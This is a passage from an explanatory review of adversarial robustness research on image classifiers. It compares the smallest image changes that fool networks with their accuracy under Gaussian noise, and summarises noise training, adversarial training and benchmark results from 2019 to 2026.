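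The gap at equal distortion size varies much more. With changes of up to 1.5 in L2 length, or 0.054 RMS, the ordinary network kept 96% accuracy against the noise attack and 8% against all attacks combined. The analysis-by-synthesis model kept 98% against the noise attack and 80% against all attacks combined.

The noise figures for Madry's network and the ordinary one are almost equal, at 5.4 and 5.2, although Ford and colleagues found a large difference in accuracy on noisy images. The two studies used different ordinary networks. They also measured different quantities, since the figures here are for the smallest noise that fools a network at least once, and Ford's are for the share of noisy images misclassified. The measured minimum distortion also depends on the attack. Madry and colleagues reported a median above 5 for their network, but an attack that needs no gradients reduced it to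 1.4.

Schott and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the length of any change that can fool analysis by synthesis. The bound averages 0.69, or 0.025 RMS, assuming their optimiser found the best reproduction of each image. The method didn't carry over to colour images, since a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Training on noise and on adversarial images

Training on noisy images can push the decision boundary away from clean images. If a flat boundary is 0.1 from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 moves 16% of noisy copies across it, and training reduces those errors by moving the boundary farther away. At a distance of 0.3, only 0.13% of copies cross, leaving few errors to correct. Noise training should help most where the boundary is within two or three σ of the image.

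On MNIST, the decision boundary is usually much further away than that. Gu and Rigazio trained their network, which had two layers of 200 units, on noise of size 0.1, although the average adversarial perturbation already had an L2 length of 2.44. This training raised the average distortion only from 0.087 to 0.095 (an L2 length of 2.66), and test error rose from 1.6% to 1.8%. Penalizing how strongly each layer responds to changes in its input worked slightly better, giving a distortion of 0.102 with a test error of 2.0%.

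Adversarial training also corrects nearby errors that random noise would almost never hit. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training both increased, on average, the amount of noise a network could withstand and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance to the nearest error.

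Noise still lowered the accuracy of their networks, even when the networks were trained and tested on the same kind of noise. The table gives the accuracy of two types of convolutional network, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 on ImageNet. Each row describes a separately trained network.

| Dataset | Noise size σ (RMS) | L2 length | Test accuracy in the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
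| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 1.4 | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 4.2 | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 8.3 | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 62.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 39 | 73.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 157 | 65.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 314 | 54.0% |

At σ = 0.15, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. On ImageNet, training with noise only slightly reduced accuracy on clean photographs, from 75.9% without noise to 74.2% with σ = 0.4.

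Training that raised accuracy in noise lowered it on some other corruptions. Ford and colleagues tested networks on a standard benchmark of image corruptions and averaged accuracy over five levels of severity for each. On ImageNet, training with noise of σ = 0.4 raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it in artificial fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast, accuracy was 92.2% for the ordinary network, 77.0% after adversarial training and 58.9% after training with noise of σ = 0.1.

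The way researchers store noisy images can affect accuracy as much as how they train the network. At the highest noise level, the noise-trained ImageNet network classified 57% of photographs correctly when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, and 10% on the benchmark's published files, which use JPEG compression. Two papers can therefore report very different accuracies for the same noise setting.

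Ford and colleagues also tested several published ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already broken. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, and Ford and colleagues proposed testing with noise as a quick way to detect defences that only obstruct the attacker's search. This check has a limit, because Madry's MNIST network would fail it even though the network does resist small changes to every pixel.

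### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary networks are still easy to fool. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tested one on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 1.3% when an attacker could change each image by up to 0.51 in L2 length, or 0.0092 RMS. When they added Gaussian noise to every image in training and in use, accuracy under the same attack rose to 49.6%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 68.5%.

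Part of that gain may come from a weakened attack rather than a more distant boundary, because adding noise while the network is in use makes its gradient unpredictable. When the change to each pixel was limited, accuracy was 25.5% under an ordinary attack but 12.0% under one that averages over the noise. Stalder and colleagues did not report an averaged attack for changes limited by L2 length in the same comparison.

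Classifiers built to resist attacks do much better. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 of them on CIFAR-10. When attacks could change an image by a distance of up to 0.5, 17 of the classifiers labelled more than half of the test images correctly, so the median distance the attacks found for these 17 was above 0.5. Changes of almost the same size made Stalder's ordinary network mislabel nearly every image. The other three classifiers had accuracies of 0%, 0.9% and 7.4%, and two of them had been trained only against changes to a limited number of pixels.

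On ImageNet, the best of the ten classifiers that Scionis and colleagues tested reached 31.3% accuracy with changes of up to 3.0. A search can only overstate the smallest change that fools a classifier, so the true median of that change must be below 3.0 for all ten.

| Classifiers | Median minimum distortion, L2 | RMS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 (Stalder's network) | Below 0.51 | Below 0.0092 |
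| 17 of 20 robust classifiers, CIFAR-10 | Above 0.5, as found by search | Above 0.0090 |
| 10 robust classifiers, ImageNet | Below 3.0 | Below 0.0077 |

(The last RMS figure assumes the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels.)

The kind of perturbation used in training has a large effect on the minimum distortion. Two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers are ResNet-18 networks from the same research group, but one was trained on L2 perturbations and the other on L∞ perturbations. Based on the areas under their robustness–perturbation curves, the L2-trained network's average minimum distortion was 45% larger than the other's when measured in L2 and 23% smaller when measured in L∞. This fits Paiton and colleagues' conclusion that training method affects the distance to the decision boundary much more than architecture does.

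Noise can also add to the protection from adversarial training. Stalder and colleagues combined the two with a filter that smooths an image but keeps its edges. Their largest network correctly classified 74.32% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the previous best. Such changes have an RMS size of at most 0.031 and an L2 length of at most 1.74. The network's accuracy was 73.0% under an attack that averaged over the noise.

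*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of the same networks against both adversarial and random changes. They trained 229 models on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 50-class version of ImageNet. Some were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. For each model, they measured accuracy under four attacks and the probability that the model still classifies an image correctly after a random change within a fixed distance.

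In most cases, adversarial training improved resistance to both attacks and random changes more than methods designed for random changes did. The latter methods kept more accuracy on clean images but gave less protection from attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a network to resist attacks generally makes it resist random changes too, but not the other way round. On Ford's CIFAR-10 benchmark, however, noise training reached 91.1% accuracy on speckle noise, compared with 81.8% for adversarial training. The difference may come from the size of the changes, since PRBench keeps random changes within a fixed distance of the image and Ford's benchmark includes severe noise.

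Other results for transformers are consistent with this but do not give distances. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks better when its training images contained stronger Gaussian noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, on eight datasets of closely related categories. As random noise increased, accuracy fell gradually on clean images but rose substantially on adversarial ones. The noise therefore changed the wrong labels of adversarial images more readily than the correct labels of clean ones, as Tabacof and Valle had found for earlier networks.

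### The ratio on larger images

The ratio of noise to minimum distortion would grow with the number of pixel values, n, even if networks were equally easy to fool on every dataset. At a 1% error rate, the half-space model gives a ratio of √n/2.33, which is 12 for MNIST, 24 for CIFAR-10 and about 170 for an ImageNet photograph with about 154,000 values. A larger ratio on photographs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that networks for photographs are more fragile.

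For the three single images discussed earlier, Ford and colleagues' measurements give the following ratios.

| Image | Noise size, RMS (L2) | Errors in noise | Nearest error found, RMS (L2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first image | 0.05 (2.77) | 1.7% | 0.0022 (0.12) | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, second image | 0.04 (2.22) | 0.21% | 0.0029 (0.159) | 14 |
| ImageNet, panda | 0.08 (31.4) | At least 0.1% | 0.00006 (0.024) | 1,300 |

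The two CIFAR-10 ratios are close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The panda image's ratio is far above it because the region for one wrong label was unusually close to the image. Three images from 2019 are too few to represent a dataset, but Ford and colleagues' medians for whole groups of images were also mostly close to the flat-boundary prediction.

The half-space model predicts that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier with a flat boundary 0.5 away from an image will have a 1% error rate at a noise size of 0.21. Scionis and colleagues did not test their classifiers on noisy images, so their results can't confirm this.

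None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 reports both minimum distortions and accuracy in Gaussian noise for the same classifiers. Stalder and colleagues tested both attacks and noise, and PRBench tested both attacks and random changes, but they fixed the size of the attacks in advance. To measure the ratio for current robust classifiers, vision transformers or CLIP, a study would have to find two distances for each image: the smallest distortion that fools the classifier and the size of the Gaussian noise that does.
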